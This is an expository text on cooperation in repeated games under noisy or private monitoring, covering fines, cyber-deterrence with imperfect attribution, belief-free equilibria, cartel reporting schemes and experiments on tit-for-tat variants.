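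Fudenberg and colleagues do not assume that the parties can pay each other money. A party can also compensate the other through its future conduct, by working while the other shirks. In the partnership game, this lowers the worker's payoff by 3 compared with mutual cooperation and raises the shirker's by only 1. If the partners aim for 1.95 each instead of 2, however, they can shift up to 0.1 of average payoff from one to the other without reducing their total of 3.9, by changing how often each shirks alone. At δ = 0.99, a fine of 2.5 today equals a shift of only about 0.025 in average future payoff. As the partners become more patient, the required shifts shrink further, so the partners can aim closer to 2 each.

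Attribution matters even more in large groups. If a thousand members share one punishment, it must depend on the number of bad results, and one member's shirking rarely changes whether the punishment is triggered. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that such collective schemes fail unless patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), grows exponentially with the size of the group. If the group audits members at random and sanctions them individually, patience need only grow slightly faster than the number of members per audit. Their example is the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, which has more than 7,000 members. The producers do not seem to fear a price war, but the federation monitors each producer's sales and can impound syrup, impose fines and ultimately seize a farm.

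### When one suspect shelters the others

The partners in these schemes apply a rule they agreed on in advance. A government hit by a cyberattack may have no such rule, and may not want to retaliate unless it is fairly sure who was responsible. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this situation with one defender and several potential attackers.

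At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and that attacker decides whether to use it. The defender then sees a signal that may suggest an attack and point to a culprit. The defender can make three kinds of mistake: a false alarm, a missed attack, and misidentification, which means blaming the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, American investigators traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

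Retaliation costs an attacker 1. The defender gains y from retaliating against the guilty party but gets y − 1, a loss, from retaliating against an innocent one. It therefore retaliates only when it thinks the probability that a suspect is guilty is more than 1 − y. An attacker compares its gain from attacking with the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation. If only one signal leads to retaliation, that increase is (β − α) times the probability that the defender responds to the signal.

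Because the defender acts on its beliefs about who attacked, each attacker's safety depends on how often the others attack. Suppose a signal that points to country B follows 60 per cent of B's attacks and 20 per cent of country A's. Leaving false alarms aside, if A and B attack equally often, B causes three-quarters of these signals. If A begins to attack three times as often as B, B causes only half. A defender that wants to be 70 per cent sure before retaliating will then stop retaliating against B, and B can attack more freely.

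Baliga and colleagues show that the model has a single equilibrium, even though the sheltering effect might seem to produce either general peace or general war, depending on what everyone expects. Blame depends on how often attackers strike relative to one another, so if they all strike twice as often, none becomes less suspect. The sheltering effect does mean that a defender cannot safely ignore its minor adversaries, because if it always blamed the main one, the others could attack without risk.

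### How better detection can weaken deterrence

A defender that detects more attacks can suffer more of them. In a hypothetical example from Baliga and colleagues, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. In each round, Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody gets an opportunity to attack, with equal probability.

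| Attack by | Iran misses it | It looks Israeli | It looks Saudi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, before the improvement | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after the improvement | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Before the improvement, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has about a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases.

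Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, the probability that a Saudi-looking attack is really Saudi falls to about 38 per cent, and Iran stops retaliating for such attacks. Saudi Arabia now has little to fear and attacks at every opportunity. More of the Israeli-looking attacks are therefore Saudi, and the probability that one is really Israeli falls to about 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating for those too, and Israel also attacks at every opportunity.

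More precise evidence can make attacks more likely even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States learns to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but finds it in only some North Korean attacks. When the code is missing, an apparent attack looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to retaliate. In the numerical version of this example, the probability of an attack rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

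Other improvements always help deterrence in the model, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks that the defender can attribute correctly. Missing an attack can even be better than detecting it without enough confidence to retaliate, because a detected but unattributed attack makes the evidence against others less clear.

These perverse effects arise because the defender decides whether to retaliate only after the event. If it could commit beforehand, every attacker would attack less often or equally often. The best commitment can mean retaliating less after some signals and more after others. In one example, a defender without commitment retaliates half the time after both a weak signal and a strong one. With commitment, it ignores the weak signal and retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong one, much as the partners did best by punishing only on strong evidence.

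### Framing

Attackers may also forge the evidence. American authorities believe that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. Baliga and colleagues find that, other things equal, an attacker is more attractive to frame if it is more aggressive or its own attacks are easier to detect and identify. A signal pointing to such an attacker is more convincing, so it draws more suspicion away from the real culprit.

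The possibility that a suspect was framed can also protect the guilty. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* discusses Titan Rain, a campaign that experts suspected the Chinese government of running. The attacks might instead have come from rogue civilians, or from another country that made them look Chinese.

Fines add a motive for framing, because the accuser collects the money. In the partnership game, a partner who could secretly raise the other's chance of a bad signal from 0.1 to 0.5 would gain 1 per period by doing so. Such framing also violates the condition of Fudenberg and colleagues, because one partner's framing and the other's shirking produce the same signal probabilities. If framing costs nothing, the partners can remove the motive only by ensuring that neither gains from the other's bad signal. They could still pay the fines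 to an outsider, but each would then lose 0.25 per period and again earn only 1.75.

### Waste and unfairness

People may object to punishing a party that complied because the punishment wastes value or because the party did nothing to deserve it. Transfers address the objection about waste, but not the one about unfairness.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, a complier pays an average of α/(β − α) = 0.25 per period in mistaken fines. Each partner loses the same amount under joint punishment, but with fines the other partner receives the money. Mistaken punishments are also milder but more frequent. Each complier pays a fine about once in ten periods, whereas under the lottery at δ = 0.95, compliers started a permanent punishment about once in 133 periods.

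The fines a complier pays and receives even out only on average. Over 100 periods, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11, compared with total earnings of 200. The average is little comfort to a partner who would find a run of fines ruinous, or who thinks that nobody should pay for something they did not do. Capitaine and colleagues suggest that parties may want a firm limit on false punishment for such reasons, which they call "risk aversion or fairness".

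The fines may never even out if one partner's signal is worse. Suppose the first partner's signal has α = 0.2 and β = 0.6, while the second's still has α = 0.1 and β = 0.5. A fine of 2.5 deters both, and their total payoff is still 4. But the first partner pays 0.5 per period on average and receives 0.25, so it earns 1.75 while the second earns 2.25, although both always comply. If they know the two false-alarm rates, a fixed payment of 0.25 per period from the second partner to the first would correct this without weakening either one's incentives. The first partner would still be fined in one period out of five on average, despite never shirking.

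## When each side sees different evidence

Most of the schemes so far rely on a signal that all parties see, so everyone knows when a punishment begins and ends. With private signals, one partner can start punishing while the other does not know that anything is wrong. Suppose each partner sees only its own signal about the other, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, and the errors are independent. When both work, exactly one of them gets a false alarm in 9.5 per cent of periods, while both get one in only 0.25 per cent.

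Suppose also that each partner defects for two periods after a bad signal and ignores new signals during that time. The first partner gets a false alarm in period 1 and defects in periods 2 and 3. The second doesn't know about the false alarm, so it treats the defection as unprovoked and defects in periods 3 and 4. In period 4 the first partner is working again, sees the second defecting, and starts another punishment. Unless another error interrupts it, this cycle repeats forever, and each partner averages 2/3 per period instead of 2. If the bad signal had been public, both would have been working again by period 4.

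### Why a complier ignores a bad signal

A partner with a private signal may also not want to punish. Wolitzky shows this with a two-period relationship. In the first period, the partners play the partnership game. In the second, which stands for the rest of the relationship, each partner chooses a friendly or a hostile continuation. They get 3 each if both choose friendly, 1 each if both choose hostile, and 0 each if their choices differ. Under the proposed agreement, both work in the first period, then each chooses friendly after a good signal and hostile after a bad one.

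The agreement holds if the signal is public, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.99. After a bad signal, each partner expects the other to be hostile, so its own best choice is to be hostile too. A partner that shirks gains 1 but loses 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 on average, ignoring discounting.

Now let each partner have its own signal, just as accurate, with independent errors. The agreement fails in four steps:

1. In equilibrium, the first partner is certain that the second worked. If it sees a bad signal, it attributes the signal to noise.
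2. Its signal also tells it nothing about what the second partner saw. Whichever signal it got, the second saw a good one with probability 0.99.
3. It therefore expects the second partner to be friendly with probability 0.99. Choosing friendly earns it 2.97 and choosing hostile earns 0.01, so it chooses friendly even after a bad signal.
4. The second partner can work this out. Nothing it does in the first period affects how the first partner will treat it, so it shirks.

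The argument does not depend on these numbers. A partner that expects compliance has the same beliefs about the other's next move after either signal. If it has a single best choice given those beliefs, it makes that choice after both signals, so its threat is empty. In any equilibrium with such strict incentives, both partners must therefore shirk in the first period at any error rate above zero. With perfect signals the threat works, because only shirking could produce a bad signal. But even if errors occur only once in a million signals, a partner that expects compliance attributes a bad signal to error, because it considers betrayal impossible.

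Green and Porter's firms also know that nobody cheated, but they all see the low price and use it as a cue to punish. Players who see only private signals have no shared cue.

Hitoshi Matsushima extended the argument to infinitely repeated games in 1991. Wolitzky presents a version in which the one-shot game has one equilibrium, the signals are independent, and any signal can follow any action. If players don't randomize and ignore information that tells them nothing about the other player's past, they can only repeat that equilibrium.

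### Nearly public signals and short memories

The second step fails if the two signals almost always agree. A partner that sees a bad signal then expects the other to have seen one too, so its best choice is to be hostile. The two-period agreement therefore still holds when the signals rarely disagree.

Longer relationships are more fragile. Mailath and Morris (1999), in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, found that even rare disagreements can give players such different views of the past that they no longer coordinate on punishment. Grim trigger can fail in this way. Suppose a bad signal has probability 0.1 if both partners work, 0.7 if one shirks and 0.9 if both shirk, and each partner's copy of the signal is occasionally wrong. One partner sees a bad signal and starts to shirk for ever, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the other saw a good signal and is still working.

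It then sees five good signals in a row. Each is three times as likely if the other partner is still working, so it now puts the chance of that at about 70 per cent. At δ = 0.9, returning to grim trigger gives a higher expected payoff than permanent defection once this chance exceeds about 18 per cent, so the partner would abandon a punishment that was supposed to be permanent.

A more tolerant trigger, which starts the punishment only at the second bad signal, has a different weakness. Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, consider a player who sees a bad signal after a long run of good ones. Under the rule, this player should keep cooperating. But if the partner's copy of the signal wrongly turns bad once in a hundred periods, then after about a hundred periods the partner is more likely to have seen one earlier bad signal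 than none. The latest bad signal would be the partner's second, so the partner is probably about to defect.

Under both rules, a single old signal can affect behavior indefinitely. Mailath and Morris show that strategies of this kind generally fail once private signals are varied enough, even if they are nearly public. Strategies that depend only on the last few signals still work if players had strict incentives to follow them under public monitoring. Each partner can be almost sure that the other saw the same recent signals, so it can predict what the other will do.

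For example, the partners could cooperate whenever the last signal was good and defect whenever it was bad. With the probabilities above and a public signal, this rule is a strict equilibrium for δ between 1/2 and 5/6. At δ = 0.8 it yields about 1.56, and it still works if the partners' copies of the signal differ rarely enough. Partners with δ = 0.9 would not follow it, because after a bad signal each would rather cooperate, hoping to produce a good signal and end the punishment early.

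Short memory lowers these partners' payoffs, since the best public lottery would yield 1.83. But the loss need not be large when errors are rare. In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall*, Mailath and Olszewski (2011) prove that patient players who see each other's actions can reach nearly all the usual payoffs with limited-memory strategies, and they extend the result to signals that are almost perfect and almost public. They also replace a flawed proof in the published version of Mailath and Morris's first article.

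### Triggers that begin with a private coin toss

If signals are independent, the partners need another way to make a bad signal informative. Tadashi Sekiguchi showed in 1997 that they can sustain cooperation by randomizing at the start. Each player secretly tosses a biased coin to choose between grim trigger and permanent defection. A bad signal may then mean that the other player chose permanent defection, so it is worth acting on.

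*Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and Obara, 2000) works out how the players' beliefs change. In the partnership game with δ = 0.4 and independent errors of 2 per cent, each partner must start with grim trigger 80 per cent of the time to make the other indifferent between the two strategies. After working, a partner who sees a good signal is 97.5 per cent sure that the other is still cooperating, while one who sees a bad signal is only 7 per cent sure.

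Even after a very long run of good signals, one bad signal reduces this confidence to just under half. The signal may be a false alarm, but the other partner could just as easily have had a false alarm in the previous period and begun to punish. A partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting at 80 per cent confidence, so defecting is now the better choice. Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, extends the method to larger groups, in which one bad signal about anyone makes a member expect defection to spread.

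This equilibrium yields about 1.46 at δ = 0.4, and more patient partners do worse. As the future becomes more valuable, a partner is willing to try cooperation even if the other is probably defecting. To keep that partner indifferent, the other must defect from the start more often. With nearly perfect signals and δ = 0.9, each would have to defect from the start about 94 per cent of the time, and almost all the gains from cooperation would be lost.

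Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, proved more generally that if players have imperfect private signals and never return to cooperation once they start defecting, any equilibrium among sufficiently patient players is worth almost no more than mutual defection. Under public monitoring, patient players can avoid this collapse by using a shared lottery to make punishment rare.

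Sekiguchi got around the problem by splitting the relationship into several interleaved games. Partners with δ = 0.9 could treat periods 1, 10, 19 and so on as one game, periods 2, 11, 20 as another, and continue this way for nine games in total. The discount factor within each is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. A partner who has started to defect in one game still cooperates in the others, so Compte's result does not apply.

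### Making the other party indifferent

In *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), Ely and Välimäki took a different approach, which does not require players to be unsure how the other started. Each player punishes a bad signal with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Michele Piccione independently found a similar solution. Economists call the result a belief-free equilibrium because a player's best choice does not depend on what they believe the other has seen.

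To simplify the algebra, let mutual cooperation be worth 1 and mutual defection 0, and let a lone defector get 1 + g and its victim −l. Halving the payoffs in the partnership game gives g = l = 0.5. Each partner's signal about the other is wrong with probability ε, so α = ε and β = 1 − ε. The two partners' errors are independent.

Each partner is in one of two modes. In the cooperative mode, it cooperates and switches to the punishing mode with probability ρ after a bad signal. In the punishing mode, it defects and switches back with probability φ after a good signal. Each partner makes these random choices privately.

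Let V be what a partner expects when the other is in the cooperative mode, and W what it expects when the other is in the punishing mode. If the other is cooperative, then

cooperating gives V = (1 − δ) + δ[V − ερ(V − W)],

defecting gives V = (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δ[V − (1 − ε)ρ(V − W)].

Both must equal V for the partner to be indifferent. Subtracting one from the other gives

δρ(V − W) = (1 − δ)g/(1 − 2ε).

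Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by 1 − δ gives the value of cooperation:

V = 1 − εg/(1 − 2ε).

If the other partner is in the punishing mode, then

cooperating gives W = −(1 − δ)l + δ[W + (1 − ε)φ(V − W)],

defecting gives W = δ[W + εφ(V − W)].

The same steps give W = εl/(1 − 2ε). With V and W known, the switching probabilities follow:

ρ = (1 − δ)g/[δ(1 − 2ε − ε(g + l))],

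and φ is the same with l in place of the first g. The scheme works if both probabilities are between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.05, g = l = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, V is about 0.97, W is about 0.03, and ρ and φ are both about 6.5 per cent. Weighted by 1 − δ, a player's payoff today against a cooperative opponent is 0.1 if it cooperates and 0.15 if it defects. Defecting also raises its risk of being punished from about 0.3 per cent to 6.2 per cent, which lowers its discounted future payoff by 0.05 and exactly cancels the gain.

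With the original payoffs and general error rates, the value of cooperation is 2 − α/(β − α), the same as under the best public lottery, even though the partners share neither a signal nor a lottery. They do need to be more patient. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, both schemes yield 1.75, but the private one requires δ of at least 0.83 and the public one only 0.59.

The value of 0.97 gives the most weight to early periods. In the example, one of the partners starts punishing after about 153 periods on average. From then on, the other partner is as likely to start punishing as the first is to return to cooperation. When both are punishing, each rarely sees the good signal that might end its punishment. Over a very long relationship, the partners would spend nearly as much time in mutual defection as in mutual cooperation.

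### Why would an indifferent party follow the rule?

A partner in this equilibrium loses nothing by ignoring its signals or by always defecting, so even a slight reason to break the rule could change its behavior. Wolitzky gives the example of small random changes in taste. A partner that slightly prefers working today would presumably work, whatever its last signal was.

A mixed equilibrium is purifiable if it approximates an equilibrium of a game in which small private changes in payoffs determine each choice. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested whether Ely and Välimäki's strategies are purifiable when players see each other's actions. The strategies are almost never purifiable if players remember only one period, but if players can use the whole history, any equilibrium in which they always mix between both actions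 is purifiable. The objection therefore applies to the simple rule but does not rule out a more complicated strategy that produces nearly the same behaviour.

An indifferent population is also easy to invade. In the example above, a permanent defector gets 0.97 against a rule-follower, just as a cooperator would, while the rule-follower gets −0.32. Two permanent defectors each get 0. Permanent defectors therefore earn more than rule-followers as soon as a population contains any of them. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, proves that every belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players ever cooperate is unstable in this sense.

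The probabilities also have to fit the discount factor exactly. A partner with δ = 0.91 who faces odds designed for δ = 0.90 strictly prefers to cooperate, and one with δ = 0.89 strictly prefers to defect. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) considers strategies that must remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. With independent private signals, only permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets this requirement, so the belief-based strategies with carefully chosen starting odds fail it too.

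An additional kind of punishment can make the strategy less sensitive to exact parameter values. *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* (Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2016) adds an action that is as good as cooperating for the player who takes it but imposes a fixed loss on the other. Players use it once after each bad signal. This deters defection if the loss is at least g/[δ(1 − 3ε)], or about 0.65 with the numbers above. A larger loss also works, so the players need not know the exact discount factor. They are still indifferent about whether to punish, because punishing gives them the same payoff as cooperating.

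In theory, patient parties can cooperate under private monitoring. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, found that belief-free strategies alone are too limited to support a folk theorem for most games other than the prisoner's dilemma. But Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem without communication or a public lottery for almost all two-player games in which each player has enough possible signals. The theorem shows that suitable strategies exist, but not whether real parties would find them or stick to them. Combining his own result with an earlier one on small changes in the signals, Heller suggests that only permanent defection is robust to both kinds of disturbance in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

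### Telling each other what they saw

Partners can avoid much of this difficulty by announcing their signals at the end of each period. The announcements are public, so both partners know when a punishment is due. In 1998, Olivier Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems for games with this kind of communication.

The partners must also have a reason to tell the truth, because a reporter has the same temptation to lie as a partner who draws the lottery number alone. The theorems remove this temptation by making a partner's own payoff independent of its report. For example, three partners could agree that the second pays the third whenever the first gives the second a bad report, so the first gains nothing by lying.

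With only two partners, no third partner can receive the fine, and paying it to an outsider wastes as much as joint punishment does. The partners can reduce this loss by reporting only at the end of long blocks, as with batched public signals. Batching is easier with independent private signals, because each partner sees only the signals about the other and cannot track its own record during the block.

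A reporter whose payoff does not depend on its report is indifferent between honesty and lying, much as players can be indifferent about punishing, but the partners now have strict reasons to work. Heller argues that such equilibria are stable in a way that belief-free ones are not, since newcomers who lie do no better than those who tell the truth. Sugaya (2012), in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Public Communication*, shows that patient players who can talk can sustain any outcome that gives them all more than an equilibrium of the game played once, provided the signals meet a mild condition.

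### Cartels that reported their sales

Several modern cartels set up reporting systems to deal with private evidence. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes markets in which sellers negotiated prices separately with industrial buyers, so neither prices nor sales were public. The lysine producers sent their monthly figures to an executive at Ajinomoto, who compiled a "scorecard" for the quarterly meetings. The citric acid cartel reported to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche and had Swiss auditors check the figures. It also used forced purchases. At a meeting in November 1991, the members decided that Haarmann and Reimer had to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland.

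Under such rules, a firm may be penalized for reporting its sales honestly, and some firms misreported them. Cheil, a member of the lysine cartel, told the European Commission that it had given the other members misleading figures. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors, and one internal memo read "Hide 1,000 tons in Thailand internal business". Audits are of limited help because a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but cannot prove that it made no others. Even so, the lysine agreement was largely successful, and citric acid producers kept very close to their planned output.

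Harrington and Skrzypacz explain how such a cartel could keep most reports honest. In their model, each firm pays the others a fixed amount for every unit it reports. This acts like an extra cost of selling, so no firm wants to undercut the agreed price. To deter under-reporting, the cartel holds a public lottery after each round of reports to decide whether to break up, and the lower the reported total, the more likely a breakup is. Firms don't want to over-report either, because a total above the highest possible demand would show that someone had lied.

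Honest firms will sometimes report a low total because demand was weak, so the cartel sometimes breaks up even though nobody lied. The loss depends on how variable demand is and how many firms there are. Suppose total sales are equally likely to be any number from 80 to 120, and that without the cartel firms would charge a fixed margin over cost. In the scheme's most efficient version, very patient firms lose 20 per cent of the gains from collusion if there are two of them, 40 per cent if there are three and 60 per cent if there are four. The scheme fails if there are six or more.

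The model matches the reports and payments between firms in the case records, but there is much less evidence for the threat to break up the cartel. Even the International Steel Agreement of 1926, which fined members $4 for each ton over quota and paid them $2 for each ton under it, did not specify what would happen if a member refused to pay.

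## Leniency, forgiveness and contrition: simple rules and human experiments

Many of the schemes described so far require exact probabilities, shared lotteries or long calculations about what a partner has seen. People usually rely on simpler rules, which differ in how they handle mistakes. Leniency means not punishing at the first bad signal. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after punishing. Contrition means accepting punishment for one's own mistaken defection without retaliating.

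In the sequence below, both partners start out cooperating, but the second defects by mistake in period 2.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First partner** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| **Second partner** | Cooperates | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The first partner is not lenient, because it punishes the mistake immediately, in period 3. It is forgiving, because it cooperates again in period 4. A lenient partner would have cooperated in period 3 and had no punishment to end. The second partner is contrite, because it does not respond to the punishment by defecting in period 4. Grim trigger is neither lenient nor forgiving. A player who waits for a second defection and then defects forever is lenient but not forgiving.

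### How one mistake traps tit-for-tat

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first period and then copies its partner's last move. The rule is forgiving, because the player cooperates again as soon as its partner does, but it is neither lenient nor contrite.

Suppose both partners use tit-for-tat and the second defects by mistake in period 2. In period 3, the first partner copies that defection, while the second copies the first's earlier cooperation. In period 4 they switch roles, and they continue taking turns to defect. Each partner's payoff alternates between 3 and −1, for an average of 1 instead of the 2 each would get from mutual cooperation.

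Only another error can end the cycle. That error may restore cooperation, but is just as likely to produce mutual defection, which again lasts until the next error. If errors turn defection into cooperation as often as the reverse, the partners eventually spend a quarter of their time in each cell of the payoff table. They cooperate half the time and each earn an average payoff of (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1.

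Rarer errors only delay this outcome. If each move goes wrong 1 per cent of the time, each partner's expected payoff in period t is 1 + 0.98ᵗ, so half of the payoff above 1 is lost after about 34 periods. As with grim trigger, more patient partners do worse, with a discounted average payoff of 1.33 at δ = 0.99 compared with 1.83 at δ = 0.9.

Retaliating also leaves the victim worse off if δ is above 1/3. At δ = 0.9, a victim that retaliates and starts the cycle can expect about 1.1 per period, compared with 2 if it ignores the slip. Fudenberg and colleagues found that tit-for-tat was not an equilibrium in any of their laboratory games with errors. In most of them, a player facing tit-for-tat would have done better by always cooperating.

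### Three ways to recover

One remedy is to let some defections pass. A player using generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability g after its partner defects. This probability is usually called forgiveness, although letting a defection pass at random is a form of leniency. In 1985 Per Molander, and in 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, worked out how large g can be without making defection advantageous.

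There are two limits, which are easiest to see when errors are rare and the partners are very patient. A partner that defects once gains 1. In the next period the other retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the defector then gets −1 instead of 2. Defecting once does not pay if 1 ≤ 3(1 − g). A partner that always defects gets 3 with probability g and otherwise 0, so permanent defection does not pay if 3g ≤ 2. With mutual defection worth 0, the formula is therefore

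g = the smaller of 1 − (defector's gain)/(victim's loss) and (payoff from mutual cooperation)/(payoff of a lone defector).

In the partnership game both expressions equal 2/3, so a player can forgive two out of three defections. An accidental defection then provokes only half a retaliatory defection on average. With errors in 1 per cent of moves, two players using this rule cooperate about 98.5 per cent of the time and earn 1.97.

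There is less room for generosity when the evidence is poor. If each partner sees only a private signal of the other's move, the limit on single defections becomes

1 ≤ 3δ(β − α)(1 − g).

With α = 0.1, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a player can leave at most about 7 per cent of bad signals unpunished. At this limit the partner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, as in a belief-free equilibrium, and the payoff is again 2 − α/(β − α), or 1.75.

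A contrite player repairs its own mistakes instead of relying on its partner's generosity. In contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Boyd analysed in 1989, each player has a good or bad standing. A player loses its good standing by defecting without justification and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing defects only when its partner is in bad standing, and that defection is justified. After defecting by mistake, a player cooperates while its partner defects once in return, as in the sequence above, and then both cooperate again. Each player receives 3 once and −1 once over the two periods, so neither comes out ahead.

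Boyd showed that the possibility of mistakes can make a cooperative rule of this kind evolutionarily stable, meaning that other rules cannot spread through a population that uses it. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that uncooperative rules are also stable in his framework. In 1995, Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod compared several remedies in computer tournaments where players occasionally made errors in carrying out their moves. Generous tit-for-tat did very well against rules whose designers had not allowed for noise, and contrite tit-for-tat did even better against rules adapted to noise.

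Contrition works only if a player knows that it has erred. Suppose the second partner cooperated but the first saw a defection. The first defects in punishment. The second sees this defection as unprovoked and punishes it in the next period. The first thinks its own defection was justified, so it treats the second's punishment as a new offence. The two then take turns retaliating, as they would under tit-for-tat.

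In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund proposed another rule, which they called win-stay, lose-shift. A player repeats its last move after a good outcome (3 or 2) and changes it after a bad one (0 or −1). It therefore cooperates if both players made the same move last time, and otherwise defects. After a slip, the victim switches to defection and the partner that slipped defects again. Both then get 0, so both switch back to cooperation.

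This rule also repairs observation errors, though this takes one period longer. If a player wrongly thinks the other defected, that player defects alone, then both defect, and then both cooperate. But a permanent defector can exploit the rule every other period, averaging 1.5 while the other player averages −0.5.

| Rule | After an error of execution | After an error of observation | Main weakness |
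|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating retaliation | Alternating retaliation | Only another error ends the cycle |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Retaliation soon dies out | Retaliation soon dies out | Too much generosity makes defection pay |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | One accepted punishment, then cooperation | Alternating retaliation | Players must know when they erred |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | One mutual defection, then cooperation | One lone and one mutual defection, then cooperation | Permanent defectors can exploit it |

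### How people treat a single partner

The most detailed evidence on such rules comes from the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues in which software reversed some of the players' moves. The 384 participants, recruited at a Harvard laboratory, played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. After every round the game continued with probability 7/8. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the treatment, so the ratio of benefit to cost ran from 1.5 to 4, compared with 3 in the partnership game.

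The table gives results from each session's last four games, when players had some experience. Leniency is the share of players who kept cooperating after their partner's first defection. Forgiveness is the share of times a player who had stopped cooperating with a defector cooperated again in the next round.

| Benefit/cost | Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
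| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 29% | 15% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 63% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 67% | 33% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |

Noise made players more lenient. At a ratio of 4, 42 per cent overlooked a first defection when there were no errors, compared with 66 and 77 per cent in the two conditions with errors. Many said afterwards that they had attributed the first defection to error. The evidence for forgiveness is weaker. Players also forgave more often with noise, but even then they resumed cooperation less than half the time.

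The experimenters also estimated which of 20 rules best explained the moves in each treatment. At a ratio of 4 and an error rate of 1/8, about 20 per cent of players seemed to use tit-for-two-tats, defecting only after the other player defected twice in a row. Another 12 per cent waited for two defections but then punished for two rounds, and 11 per cent waited for three rounds with a defection and then defected for ever. Only 7 per cent used ordinary tit-for-tat. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium in that treatment. The experimenters had expected players to find it strange to cooperate just after both had defected, as that rule requires.

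Lenient strategies did well where cooperation was an equilibrium. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 4, a player using tit-for-two-tats could expect about 29.7 points per game against the mixture of rules that people used. Grim trigger would have earned 24.0, and permanent defection 21.0. Nevertheless, 23 per cent of players seemed to defect permanently. Many of them rarely tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. At a ratio of 1.5, where permanent defection was the only equilibrium, it also earned the most.

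Tit-for-two-tats succeeded partly because nobody took full advantage of it. In the partnership game, a player who alternates between defection and cooperation against it never triggers a punishment and averages 2.5. Noise can make other lenient rules more secure. One such rule is to defect for ever after two consecutive bad rounds. A partner could safely defect once at the start if there were no errors, but errors make even one defection risky because a second bad round might follow by accident. At a ratio of 4, this rule was an equilibrium for error rates between about 3 and 28 per cent, but not without errors.

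The limit on generosity gives a rough measure of whether players were too lenient. In these games, a player who responds only to the last move must retaliate against at least 38 per cent of defections at a ratio of 4, 61 per cent at 2.5 and 76 per cent at 2. At a ratio of 1.5, even certain retaliation is not enough. Players retaliated against about a third of first defections at each of the three higher ratios, which is close to the minimum only at a ratio of 4. Many punished a second defection more reliably, which made up for some of the shortfall. The experimenters also tried exploitative rules that start with a defection. The best cooperative rule would have earned 5.3 per cent less than the best of these at a ratio of 2, but only 0.2 per cent less at 4.

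Kindness does not seem to explain the leniency. Players also divided money between themselves and a stranger, and those who gave more away were no more lenient in the repeated game. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in Economics*, repeated 18 economics experiments and found a significant effect in the original direction in 11, including the one by Fudenberg and colleagues.

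### Showing players what their partner intended

If players are lenient because they suspect an error, they should need leniency less when they can see what their partner meant to do. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this in the same game, again with an error rate of 1/8, but showed players both their partner's intended move and the actual one.

| Benefit/cost | Intentions hidden | Intentions shown | No errors |
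|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 32% cooperation | 60% | 49% |
| 4 | 59% cooperation | 75% | 78% |

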